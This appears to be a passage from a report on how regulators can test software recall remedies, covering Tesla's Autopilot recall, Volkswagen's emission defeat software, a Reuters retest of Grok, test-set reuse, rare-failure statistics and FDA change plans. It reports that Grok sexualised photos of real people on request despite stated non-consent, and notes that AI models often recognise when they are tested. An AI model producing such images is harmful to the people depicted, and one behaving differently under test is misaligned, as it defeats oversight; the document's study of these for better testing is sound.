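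The agency's own test is more direct evidence about one part of the remedy. Staff at its Vehicle Research and Test Center compared cars before and after the update, covering the driver-facing camera in the updated condition, and could not identify any difference in when the sequence of warnings began. Krisher (2024), in the Associated Press story *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, reported this as a finding about the warnings in general, but it concerns only when they start. It also leaves open whether they start sooner when the camera can see the driver. Covering the camera was still a good test because the recall was about misuse, and a driver who wants to look at a phone has a reason to cover the camera.

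A fair test also uses the settings that arrive with the update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. But in cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. The test centre's staff found that drivers could change it while driving. A test with the setting on would measure a configuration that many owners may never have used.

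NHTSA sent Tesla 17 numbered requests on 6 May 2024, with answers due by 1 July and penalties of up to $27,168 a day for each violation. Much of what it asked for would let it do the tests and calculations that the first 20 crashes could not support:

- For each week since the recall, it wanted the miles driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. Dividing crashes by miles gives two rates for the same weeks and the same weather. The comparison isn't perfect, since owners who put off an update may also drive differently.
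- For each crash, it wanted the software version, the number of warnings on that drive, and the time between the last warning and the impact. If warnings came in good time and drivers ignored them, an earlier warning would not help much.
- For each of the five parts, it asked whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes the change would prevent, how it had calculated the figure, and whether it had tried the design on people.
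- For the single-pull setting, it asked how many cars had it on and how many had it off, week by week.

It also asked how Tesla finds out about crashes, since the rates wouldn't mean much without that information. And it asked about every relevant software change made since July 2023 or due within the next 120 days. Tesla had already released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. Such updates complicate any test of the remedy, because if fewer cars skidded off wet roads in later months, the hydroplaning update might be the cause.

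The questions about trials on people are central to this defect, because a test centre can time a warning but only a trial with drivers can show whether it works. A proper test would recruit ordinary drivers, give some the old version and some the new, and measure how quickly they take over when the car makes a mistake. Tracking their eyes would not be enough. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Krisher that a driver can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". In the same article, Koopman doubted that Tesla had much analysis to show that the changes would improve safety.

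As of December 2026, no closing report on this recall query is known, although the query opened more than two and a half years earlier and NHTSA's target is eight months. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated independent list, shows it as open. The drivers of two million cars therefore still have no official answer on whether the December 2023 remedy was adequate.

### Volkswagen's diesels and Grok's images

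California's air regulator reached an answer much faster in 2015, on a software recall by Volkswagen. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had found that two of the company's diesel models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen offered a technical explanation and, in December 2014, began recalling about 500,000 cars to update their engine software.

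The California Air Resources Board began testing the remedy on 6 May 2015 and described the results in a letter to Volkswagen that September. Its staff ran a 2012 model-year car with the new software through the standard laboratory cycles and drove it on ordinary roads carrying portable instruments. The car failed the limit on some of the standard cycles. On the road, the new software reduced emissions somewhat, but they were still much too high. Staff then devised a laboratory cycle that repeated one phase of the standard test. At first the new software increased the dose of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, but the dose was too small and emissions kept rising throughout the run.

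The board gave Volkswagen these results on 8 July. On 3 September the company admitted that its cars contained software designed to defeat the emission controls. The software detected official tests and ran the controls fully only during them.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so the case does not involve a learned model going wrong, but the same method of testing can expose defects in one. The board did not have to read the code. It needed a car, a measuring instrument, a legal limit, and a way of driving that Volkswagen had not prepared for. Most defects in learned models have no such numerical limit, but a regulator can supply one by setting a pass mark.

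Recent AI models often recognise that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The board's road test suggests that a regulator could partly address this by making some of the test indistinguishable from ordinary use and checking whether the results differ from those of the rest.

Reuters carried out a useful retest in early 2026 without a laboratory or the maker's help. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been turning photos of real people into sexualised images, and the social network X announced new limits. Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Grok did so for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Its public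 account on X no longer posted as many of these images as before, but the chatbot still made them on request.

The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them. This was a good control because it showed that a chatbot can refuse such requests. But the reporters had no results for the same requests from before the limits, so nobody can tell from the counts how much the limits achieved. The fall from 82% to 67% between the two rounds is weak evidence of progress, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The requests were also not a random sample of what users ask for. These weaknesses matter little to the main finding, since 29 failures in 43 attempts are plenty to show that the problem remained.

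### How a secret test wears out

A maker that fails a test will normally change the remedy and try again, and each try is another chance to pass by luck. If a bad remedy has a 5% chance of passing, it fails 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten bad remedies passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If each bad remedy has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in twenty tries is 64%. This assumes that the maker learns nothing between tries and that each try is independent. To keep the overall risk at 5% across ten tries, the regulator would have to cut each bad remedy's chance of passing to about 0.5%, which normally takes many more test cases. Alternatively, it can use new cases for every try or limit the number of tries. At a minimum, it should require the maker to report every attempt, since a pass on the tenth try is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

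Luck is a milder problem than makers adjusting their systems in response to test results. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated how much this can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 records for building a model and another 10,000 for testing it. Each record had 10,000 measurements and a randomly chosen label, so any model would be right about half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that happened to correlate slightly with the label in both sets, then built a model from 500 of them. The model scored about 63% on the test records because it combined many slight correlations that were there by chance.

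The same researchers proposed a way to answer a maker's questions while giving away very little. In a regulator's hands, it would work like this:

1. The maker submits a new version with the score it got on its own cases, say 99.0%.
2. The regulator's computer works out the score on the secret cases, say 98.6%.
3. If the two differ by less than a set threshold, such as one point with a little random noise added, the computer returns only the maker's own 99.0%. The maker learns that the scores roughly agree.
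4. If they differ by more, the computer returns the secret score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such disclosures.
5. When the budget is gone, the regulator retires the cases.

In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. The mathematics guarantees that reported scores stay close to the true values for a given number of questions, even if the maker chooses each question after seeing all the earlier answers.

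The guarantee assumes that the maker's cases and the secret ones come from the same population. If the regulator has deliberately filled its test with low sun and hidden buses, the scores will nearly always disagree, and the budget will soon run out. The noise also makes rare failures hard to measure. Noise of a tenth of a percentage point hardly affects a score of 90%, but it is twice as large as a failure rate of 5 in 10,000.

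Medical software is a better fit, because its accuracy is often well short of 100% and good test data is scarce. Specialists may have to read every scan, and some patients need months of follow-up before anyone knows the right answer, so a maker with a new version will be tempted to reuse the old test set. Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner simulated such reuse in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (2018). Reuse made the software look better than it was, even when the developer received only an overall score each time. The method from Dwork and colleagues removed much of the exaggeration but made the scores slightly less certain. The results suggest that keeping the cases secret is not enough to keep a test set reliable, though they don't show how often real makers overfit a test in this way.

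The simplest protection is to collect new cases, and Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) made that a condition of accepting a repair. They worked with safety classifiers, models that read exchanges between users and a chatbot and block the unsafe ones. Such a classifier gets worse when users turn to a kind of harm it has rarely encountered. Sandoval and Topcu put a small correcting layer around the classifier, and most of their repairs change only that layer.

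When monitoring raises an alarm, the operator labels 300 fresh exchanges and uses them to adjust the layer. It then tests the result on another 300 that no adjustment has used. To pass, the repaired system must catch at most five percentage points less of the unsafe exchanges than before the trouble started, and wrongly block at most five points more of the harmless ones. If it fails, the operator labels 300 more and tries again, up to four times. In 100 simulated episodes, 79 repairs passed, 64 of them at the first attempt. In the other 21, the procedure required fine-tuning the classifier itself.

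Even this test probably became slightly less reliable with reuse. Sandoval and Topcu report that the most labels any episode used was 1,500, which is exactly four rounds of 300 plus a single test of 300. The test cases therefore seem to have stayed the same between attempts, so a fourth attempt would have been tested on the same cases as the three that failed before it. The harm is likely to be modest, because only 15 repairs passed on a later attempt than the first.

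The pass mark is a bigger weakness because it required only that performance stay near the old level, so a repair could pass without improving anything. Only 44 of the 79 repairs caught a larger share of the unsafe test exchanges than the unrepaired system did. Chance also affected the results, since the measured share had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. In one episode that needed fine-tuning, the researchers repeated the training five times with different random starts. All five results met the standard on a larger set of cases, but on a fresh set of 300, one failed by a single unsafe exchange.

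## How much data shows that a rare failure has become rarer

How much a clean record proves depends on the number of exposures, the occasions on which the failure could have happened. A fleet that passes one stopped school bus in every 1,000, on average, would still get through 1,000 encounters without a failure more than a third of the time. A repaired fleet with no failures in 1,000 encounters could therefore still have that failure rate.

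### What a clean record proves

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent exposures without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is very close to *e*^(−*np*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since *e*^(−3) ≈ 0.05, this happens when *np* = 3, so

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a regulator needs about 30,000 exposures without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a run that long with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

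The data can still support the claim after a single failure, but it takes more data to do so. With *m* = *np* expected failures, the chance of at most one failure is *e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% at *m* ≈ 4.7. The same method gives the other rows.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Exposures needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
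| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

The invented fleet that passed five buses in 10,000 meetings after its update has an upper bound of 10.5 in 10,000, so it meets a pass mark of 15 in 10,000 even allowing for luck. If the pass mark were 8 in 10,000, the result would be in dispute, because the observed rate of 5 is below the mark but the upper bound is above it. A regulator should decide in advance which figure has to meet the mark. The upper bound is the better choice, since a small fleet can easily get a low observed rate by luck.

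### Comparing before with after

An upper bound limits how often the system fails now, but it doesn't establish that the remedy made any difference. Suppose a fleet had 8 failures in 100,000 exposures before the remedy and 2 in 100,000 after it. The observed rate has fallen fourfold. If nothing had really changed, each of the ten failures would have been equally likely to fall in either period, like the toss of a coin. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. One of them puts no failures in the later period, 10 put one there and 45 put two, so the chance of a split at least this favourable is

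(1 + 10 + 45) / 1024 = 56/1024 ≈ 5.5%

That narrowly misses the customary 5% threshold. The threshold is only a convention, but the range of rates that fit the data is wide too. It can be found by asking how lopsided the coin could be before two or fewer failures in the later period became a one-in-twenty event. On that test, the new rate could still be slightly higher than the old one. Larger samples with the same fourfold fall are much more convincing:

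| Exposures in each period | Failures before, after | Chance of such a split if nothing changed | Highest new rate that fits, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8, 2 | 5.5% | 103% |
| 200,000 | 16, 4 | 0.6% | 67% |
| 500,000 | 40, 10 | 0.001% | 46% |

Even with 50 recorded failures, the data firmly support only the conclusion that the failure rate has halved. If a recall follows four or fewer failures, an equally long period without any can't meet the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Even if the failure rate hadn't changed, all four failures would fall in the earlier period one time in sixteen, or about 6%. In such cases, the regulator has to wait for more exposures or rely on other evidence.

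The comparison to a fair coin holds only if both periods contain the same number of exposures. If the later period had only 50,000, half as many as the earlier one, each failure would have a one-in-three chance of falling there even if the failure rate hadn't changed. The chance of two or fewer of the ten failures falling there would be about 30%, so the same ten incidents would be hardly any evidence of a repair.

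Regulators also tend to open a case after a bad run, which makes the "before" figure too high. A hazard with a steady average of 4 failures per 100,000 exposures will produce 8 or more in about one of every twenty sets of 100,000. An agency that watches twenty such hazards should expect one to look alarming by chance, and that one will probably improve next time whatever the maker does. Where the dates allow, a fairer "before" period runs from when the case opens to when the remedy arrives.

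### What breaks the calculation

All these formulas assume that exposures are independent, but on the road they often aren't. Suppose a car completes 30,000 meetings without a failure, 100 at each of 300 bus stops. If a car that handles a stop once nearly always handles it again, the data count as closer to 300 exposures than 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of visits per stop and ρ is the correlation between visits to the same stop. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts 30,000 exposures to about 2,750 and raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

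A change of season can make a defect look fixed when it isn't. A car might fail 50 times per 100,000 exposures in low sun and twice per 100,000 otherwise. It will then average 8 failures per 100,000 in a season when an eighth of its exposures are in low sun, and 2 in a season with no low sun, even if its software hasn't changed. A move to an easier city can have the same effect. A regulator can avoid this error by comparing failure rates under the same conditions, such as low sun, but each comparison then includes fewer failures, so more data is needed.

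That requires good logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a sufficient record, in which the car logs each decision with the software version, the sensor inputs and the conditions. An assessor can then select a subset of the decisions, such as those made by version 5.2 at dry urban junctions, by day and at a given speed.

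A clean record is proportionally weaker evidence when some failures go unreported. If only half of all failures are recorded, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. A before-and-after comparison is still valid if the same share of failures goes unreported in both periods, but a recall can change that share, for example by making bus drivers more alert to the fault.

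Reports that lack detail can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. They asked how much further clean operation would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. A finite amount was enough when the record showed only that the monitor had failed, but no amount was enough when the record gave the type of failure and the assessor had assumed only a minimum for the total failure rate. A good monitor might almost never fail in that way, so the type could be evidence of a bad one, which the vaguer record hid. This worst case disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. But it means a calculation that looks cautious can still be too optimistic.

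The most awkward problem with learned models is that makers keep replacing them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the version of the software that the claim covers. A fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week needs 15 weeks to collect 30,000 exposures. If its maker releases a new version every six weeks, no version gets past 12,000 exposures, and the lowest possible upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5 in 10,000.

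### Failures too rare to test for

Killing someone is a rarer failure than passing a school bus. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the 3/*n* rule to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

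Cars that do sometimes kill people need far more test miles. If their true death rate is 20% below the human one, a trial of 5 billion miles has only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. If the death rate is only 5% lower, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little at 5 billion miles, where about 43 deaths are expected.

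Fleets are also now larger than the assumed 100 cars. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in autumn 2025, 275 million miles would take less than three years, though 11 billion would still take about a century. But even the shorter period would include many software releases, so the mileage would cover a series of systems rather than just the one on the road at the end.

Regulators can get an answer sooner by counting a more common event. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that the injury rate matches that of human drivers. Counting how often vehicles pass stopped school buses, rather than how many children they injure, takes this approach further. It works only if the share of passings that injure someone stays about the same, and a remedy can change that share. If a remedy stops only the slow passings, the count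 falls but most of the danger remains.

Considering mileage alone may also be too pessimistic, because nobody puts a car on the road without some reason to think it safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that earlier evidence using conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the few beliefs an assessor can justify and draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In the paper's example, this reduces the death-free distance needed from 275 million miles to 69 million. Once deaths occur, the distance needed is prohibitive under every method the paper compares.

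The difficulty is older than driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined a common requirement for aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, they showed, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a chance of running for another *t* hours of

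*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor first needs to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Repairs make it harder to show that failures have become rarer. Most statistical models of improving software assume that each correction works, or that occasional bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini objected that for safety-critical software "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

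They also found diminishing returns. In tests of one command-and-control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up and get corrected early, so later corrections remove rarer ones. This limits what a regulator can infer from a maker's rate of progress. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of improving software to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating its cars. A trend across releases is useful evidence about a maker, but the latest release could still have made things worse.

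### Carrying evidence from the old version to the new

IEC 61508, a major standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a good record in use only for an identical system in identical conditions, so each new release must discard nearly everything known about the old version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin a system. The old record is seldom worthless for a learned model either, though their argument is weaker there because retraining can alter every weight.

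*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for working out how much of the evidence about an old version an assessor can carry over to a new one. The assessor states a confidence *c* that the new version fails no more often than the old one, along with whatever is known about the old one. The method then calculates the highest expected failure rate under any set of beliefs that fits those statements.

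If the old version is known to fail 1 time in 1,000 and *c* is 90%, the worst expected failure rate for the new version before any testing is about 10%, because the remaining doubt allows for a version that fails every time. Tests without failures soon rule out such a version. But they can't bring the worst expected rate below 1 in 1,000, even if *c* is 100%, because a version that is no worse than the old one may still be exactly as bad.

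An assessor who knows more about the old version can do better. In another of their examples, the old version's failure rate is uncertain but averages about 10 in 10,000, with some chance that it is much lower. The table gives the worst expected failure rate of the new version, per 10,000 uses.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | After 100,000 | Limit, however many tests |
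|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the effect of a small doubt about the improvement. There is a 10% chance that the old version's failure rate is below 1.05 in 10,000. An assessor who is only 90% sure of the improvement can't rule out that the other 10% covers exactly those cases, in which the old version rarely failed and the new one fails more often. More clean tests can't remove that possibility, so the assessor needs better reasons for believing in the improvement.

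For an ordinary bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for the chance that it makes things no worse, since programmers succeed more often than they do harm. In the same example, that figure gives a limit of about 7 in 10,000, hardly better than the old average of 10 in 10,000. To justify a higher figure, a regulator could look at the maker's past releases. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini used in 1993, an assessor who starts with no opinion and has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight releases in a row that demonstrably made things no worse would justify 90%, and 98 would justify 99%.

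Some remedies justify more confidence than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of a separate safety monitor that can only trigger a protective action. If the monitor doesn't otherwise interfere, the new system can fail only where the old one also failed, so its failure rate can't be higher, whatever the old rate was. A monitor that can only keep a car stationary beside a school bus comes close to meeting this condition, but a retrained model doesn't, because it can fail in situations that the old model handled correctly.

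Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse shouldn't simply take the range of failure rates considered plausible for the old version and update it with the new test results. This method is optimistic, though it seems cautious, because a clean run shifts belief towards the very low rates in that range. The new version might be better only where the old one was bad, and just enough to pass the tests, in which case the clean run isn't evidence of a very low failure rate.

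In a recall, evidence carried over from the old version has a more basic weakness, because the old version is the defective one. If the old version passed 20 buses in 10,000, knowing that the new version is no worse doesn't help show that it meets a limit of 15 in 10,000. The old record is more useful for the things the old version did well.

Earlier evidence can also help when the software stays the same and the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car moving from winter to summer driving, where hazardous situations are less common (9% of the total instead of 14%). They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 clean winter situations could replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer situations, adding the winter record raised confidence from 84% to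 90% that the car met its target, and further winter driving raised it by less and less. They leave software updates for future work. A clean summer would not support the same claim about the following winter, because hazardous situations are more common in winter.

### Hard cases and simulators

Testing in the conditions where failures are most likely can greatly reduce the number of tests, but the saving depends on how much harder those conditions are. Take again the test with half its cases in low sun, which accounts for only 6% of real meetings with school buses. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 on the road, the regulator needs:

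- 3,600 clean cases, if the car fails only in low sun
- 8,400, if it fails ten times as often in low sun as elsewhere
- 30,000, if low sun makes no difference.

The middle figure comes from comparing the two mixtures. If the failure rate outside low sun is *q*, the test rate is 0.5 × 10*q* + 0.5 × *q* = 5.5*q* and the road rate is 0.06 × 10*q* + 0.94 × *q* = 1.54*q*. The road rate is 28% of the test rate, so the regulator needs 28% of 30,000 cases.

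Salako and colleagues give two conditions under which the failure rate on the road is no higher than in a test weighted towards hard cases. First, each type of case must have the same mixture in the test as on the road, so that low sun on the test track is as varied as low sun in the city. Second, the types that the test over-represents must be the harder ones. These conditions provide a margin of safety, but reducing the amount of test data also requires knowing how much harder those types are.

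A remedy can change which conditions are hardest for the car. The maker has probably trained the new version on low sun, because the old version failed there, so the remaining failures may occur in other conditions. If the car now does worse under cloud than in low sun, a test made up mostly of low-sun cases will make it look safer than it is. The regulator should therefore re-estimate how difficult each condition is for the new version, and keep enough ordinary cases in the test to detect a change.

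In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made far more testing possible. But with simulated tests, they wrote, the doubt moves to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure is right.

Checking the simulator against reality also takes a lot of data. Suppose a regulator runs 300 randomly chosen cases both in the simulator and with a real car, and the real car never fails a case that it passed in the simulator. By the 3/*n* rule, such disagreements could still occur in up to 1 in 100 cases, so the failure rate on the road could be higher than the simulated rate by that much, even after a million simulated runs without a failure. To reduce that margin to 1 in 10,000 by comparison alone, the regulator would need 30,000 real cases, as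 many as for testing the car directly.

Simulation therefore reduces the number of road tests needed only if the regulator has other reasons to trust it, such as measurements showing that its cameras respond to glare as real ones do. Concentrating the paired runs on conditions that are hard to simulate also helps. If all 300 are in low sun, which accounts for 6% of encounters, and the results agree every time, disagreements there could add at most 6% of 1%, or 6 in 10,000, to the overall rate. For the other 94% of encounters, the regulator would still have to trust the simulator.

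## Checking that the remedy has not caused new failures

A remedy can fix the defect and still make the product more dangerous, because changing a model's shared weights can alter unrelated behaviour. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it minimises the average error over all the examples, without constraining what the model does in any particular case (*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, 2024). A change that corrects two examples but introduces an error on a third therefore counts as an improvement.

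### What an average hides

Take a test of 10,000 cases on which a repair raises accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| **Old version wrong** | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

The improvement is real. If the new version were no better than the old one, each of the 350 cases that changed would be equally likely to have been fixed or broken, and a split as favourable as 200 fixed and 150 broken would happen less than 1% of the time. But a third of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make.

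*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls such cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, here 150/10,000 = 1.5%. The positive flip rate, the share that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, is 2.0%. The gain in accuracy is the difference between the two, 0.5 percentage points. If the maker reports only that gain, a regulator cannot tell whether the new version broke 150 cases or none.

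Retraining a model often causes errors on cases it used to get right, even when nobody is trying to change its behavior. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy. Even replacing an early network with a far more accurate one caused new errors on 3%. Fine-tuning and direct editing can also cause errors on cases that a model used to handle correctly.

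The rate can mislead when comparing products because it can never exceed the new version's error rate, so an accurate system automatically gets a low figure. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by the one expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.045 ≈ 4.3%, so the relative rate is 1.5/4.3 ≈ 35%.

Makers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model when its output differed from the old model's, with extra weight on the images the old model had got right. On one large collection of images, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of several models cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.7%, but took about 15 times as many parameters. Giving more weight in training to the images the old model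 had got right, without this penalty, hardly helped on this collection and made things worse on another.

These models were image classifiers, for which every picture has one right label, whereas the behaviour of a car or a chatbot is harder to mark as right or wrong. Still, the method suits a safety remedy, since it mostly copies the old model where the old model was right. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the maker used something like it. The regulator shouldn't accept a low flip rate by itself, because a maker can get a rate of zero by shipping the old, defective model again.

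### Choosing what to recheck

No regulator can recheck everything, but someone has to examine the individual failures, because counting them doesn't show how much they matter. If a remedy fixes 200 failures and causes 150 new ones, the new ones may matter more or less than the old. Most people would accept a car that brakes needlessly for 150 plastic bags if it no longer fails to detect 200 cyclists.

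The regulator can find regressions without labelling every recording. It can run both versions on a large set of unlabelled recordings and have people examine only those where the outputs differ. If there are only two possible answers, such as stop or go, these will include every regression. At the rates in the example, reviewers would examine 350 of every 10,000 recordings. They would not find the 300 cases that both versions get wrong.

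Some functions are worth testing on every release, whatever the maker says it changed, because a failure in one of them can kill someone. For a car, these include detecting pedestrians and braking for them. The test set has to be large enough to reveal rare failures.

The next functions to test are those that depend on whatever changed. For example, a regulator who had asked Waymo to list everything that relied on its new prediction method might have had the courtesy feature tested before the August 2025 release.

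The regulator needs separate results for each group of people and each kind of place, because an average can hide a large drop in accuracy in a small group. Suppose night scenes make up 300 of the 10,000 cases and account for 60 of the 150 new failures, and the update corrects no earlier errors at night. Accuracy at night then drops from 95% to 75%, even though overall accuracy rises to 95.5%. However, a regulator who checks 40 groups at the customary 5% significance threshold should expect about two false alarms even if the update made no group worse. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect fresh cases for that group, and only a second bad result is good grounds for rejecting the remedy.

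The regulator should also check for defects it has already closed, because retraining can bring an old failure back and by then people may have stopped looking for it. It can do this by keeping the test from every closed case and running it on each later release. The maker has probably seen those cases and may train on them, so the regulator should add new variants of each.

### Change plans for medical devices

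The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in writing such checks into its procedures. It assesses a device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, so significant changes generally need a new application. This approach suits software poorly, so the FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker states in advance what it will change, how it will test each change and what result is good enough.

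The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes its three parts as a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA's 2024 edition has the same parts and sets out the process in detail:

1. The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. None of them may alter the device's intended use.
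2. For each change, it writes down how it will collect data, retrain, test and release. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites from the training data. The maker sets the pass marks now.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.
4. FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
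5. When the maker later makes a change, it tests the result against both the original device and the most recent version. It also checks that functions it did not mean to change still meet their specifications.
6. If the change passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

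In the last step, a maker may repeat a failed test if its own analysis traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a scanner was broken, but it also gives a maker with a marginal update an incentive to blame the failure on an unrelated cause. An inspector should ask to see the results of every attempt.

A plan also covers only changes the maker foresaw, and most defects that lead to a recall are unexpected. A plan could include retraining to improve accuracy for an under-represented group of patients, but it almost certainly would not include a new component to stop a failure that nobody had imagined. That component would probably need a fresh application. Plans are therefore more useful for the updates that follow a remedy than for the remedy itself.

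Few AI-enabled devices have an authorised predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

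Under FDA's quality rules, a maker that corrects a problem must check that the correction works and that it does not harm the device, whether or not the maker has a plan. This duty was previously in section 820.100 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that FDA's rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, since 2 February 2026. The standard's clause on corrective action requires both checks. It sets no figure for how many new errors count as harm, so the maker chooses the test and an inspector can judge it only afterwards. Even so, these requirements go further than what US vehicle law requires in a recall report.

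### One update made under a plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1, so the update cannot cause new errors in those patients.

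In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. IMVARIA's own staff were among the authors. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

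The paper doesn't report flips, but we can calculate them from its figures. Version 2 got six more patients right overall, and the two versions disagreed on ten, so version 2 must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones, a negative flip rate of 0.7%. The published uncertainty ranges imply that one new error was a missed case of the disease that version 1 had caught, and the other was a false alarm.

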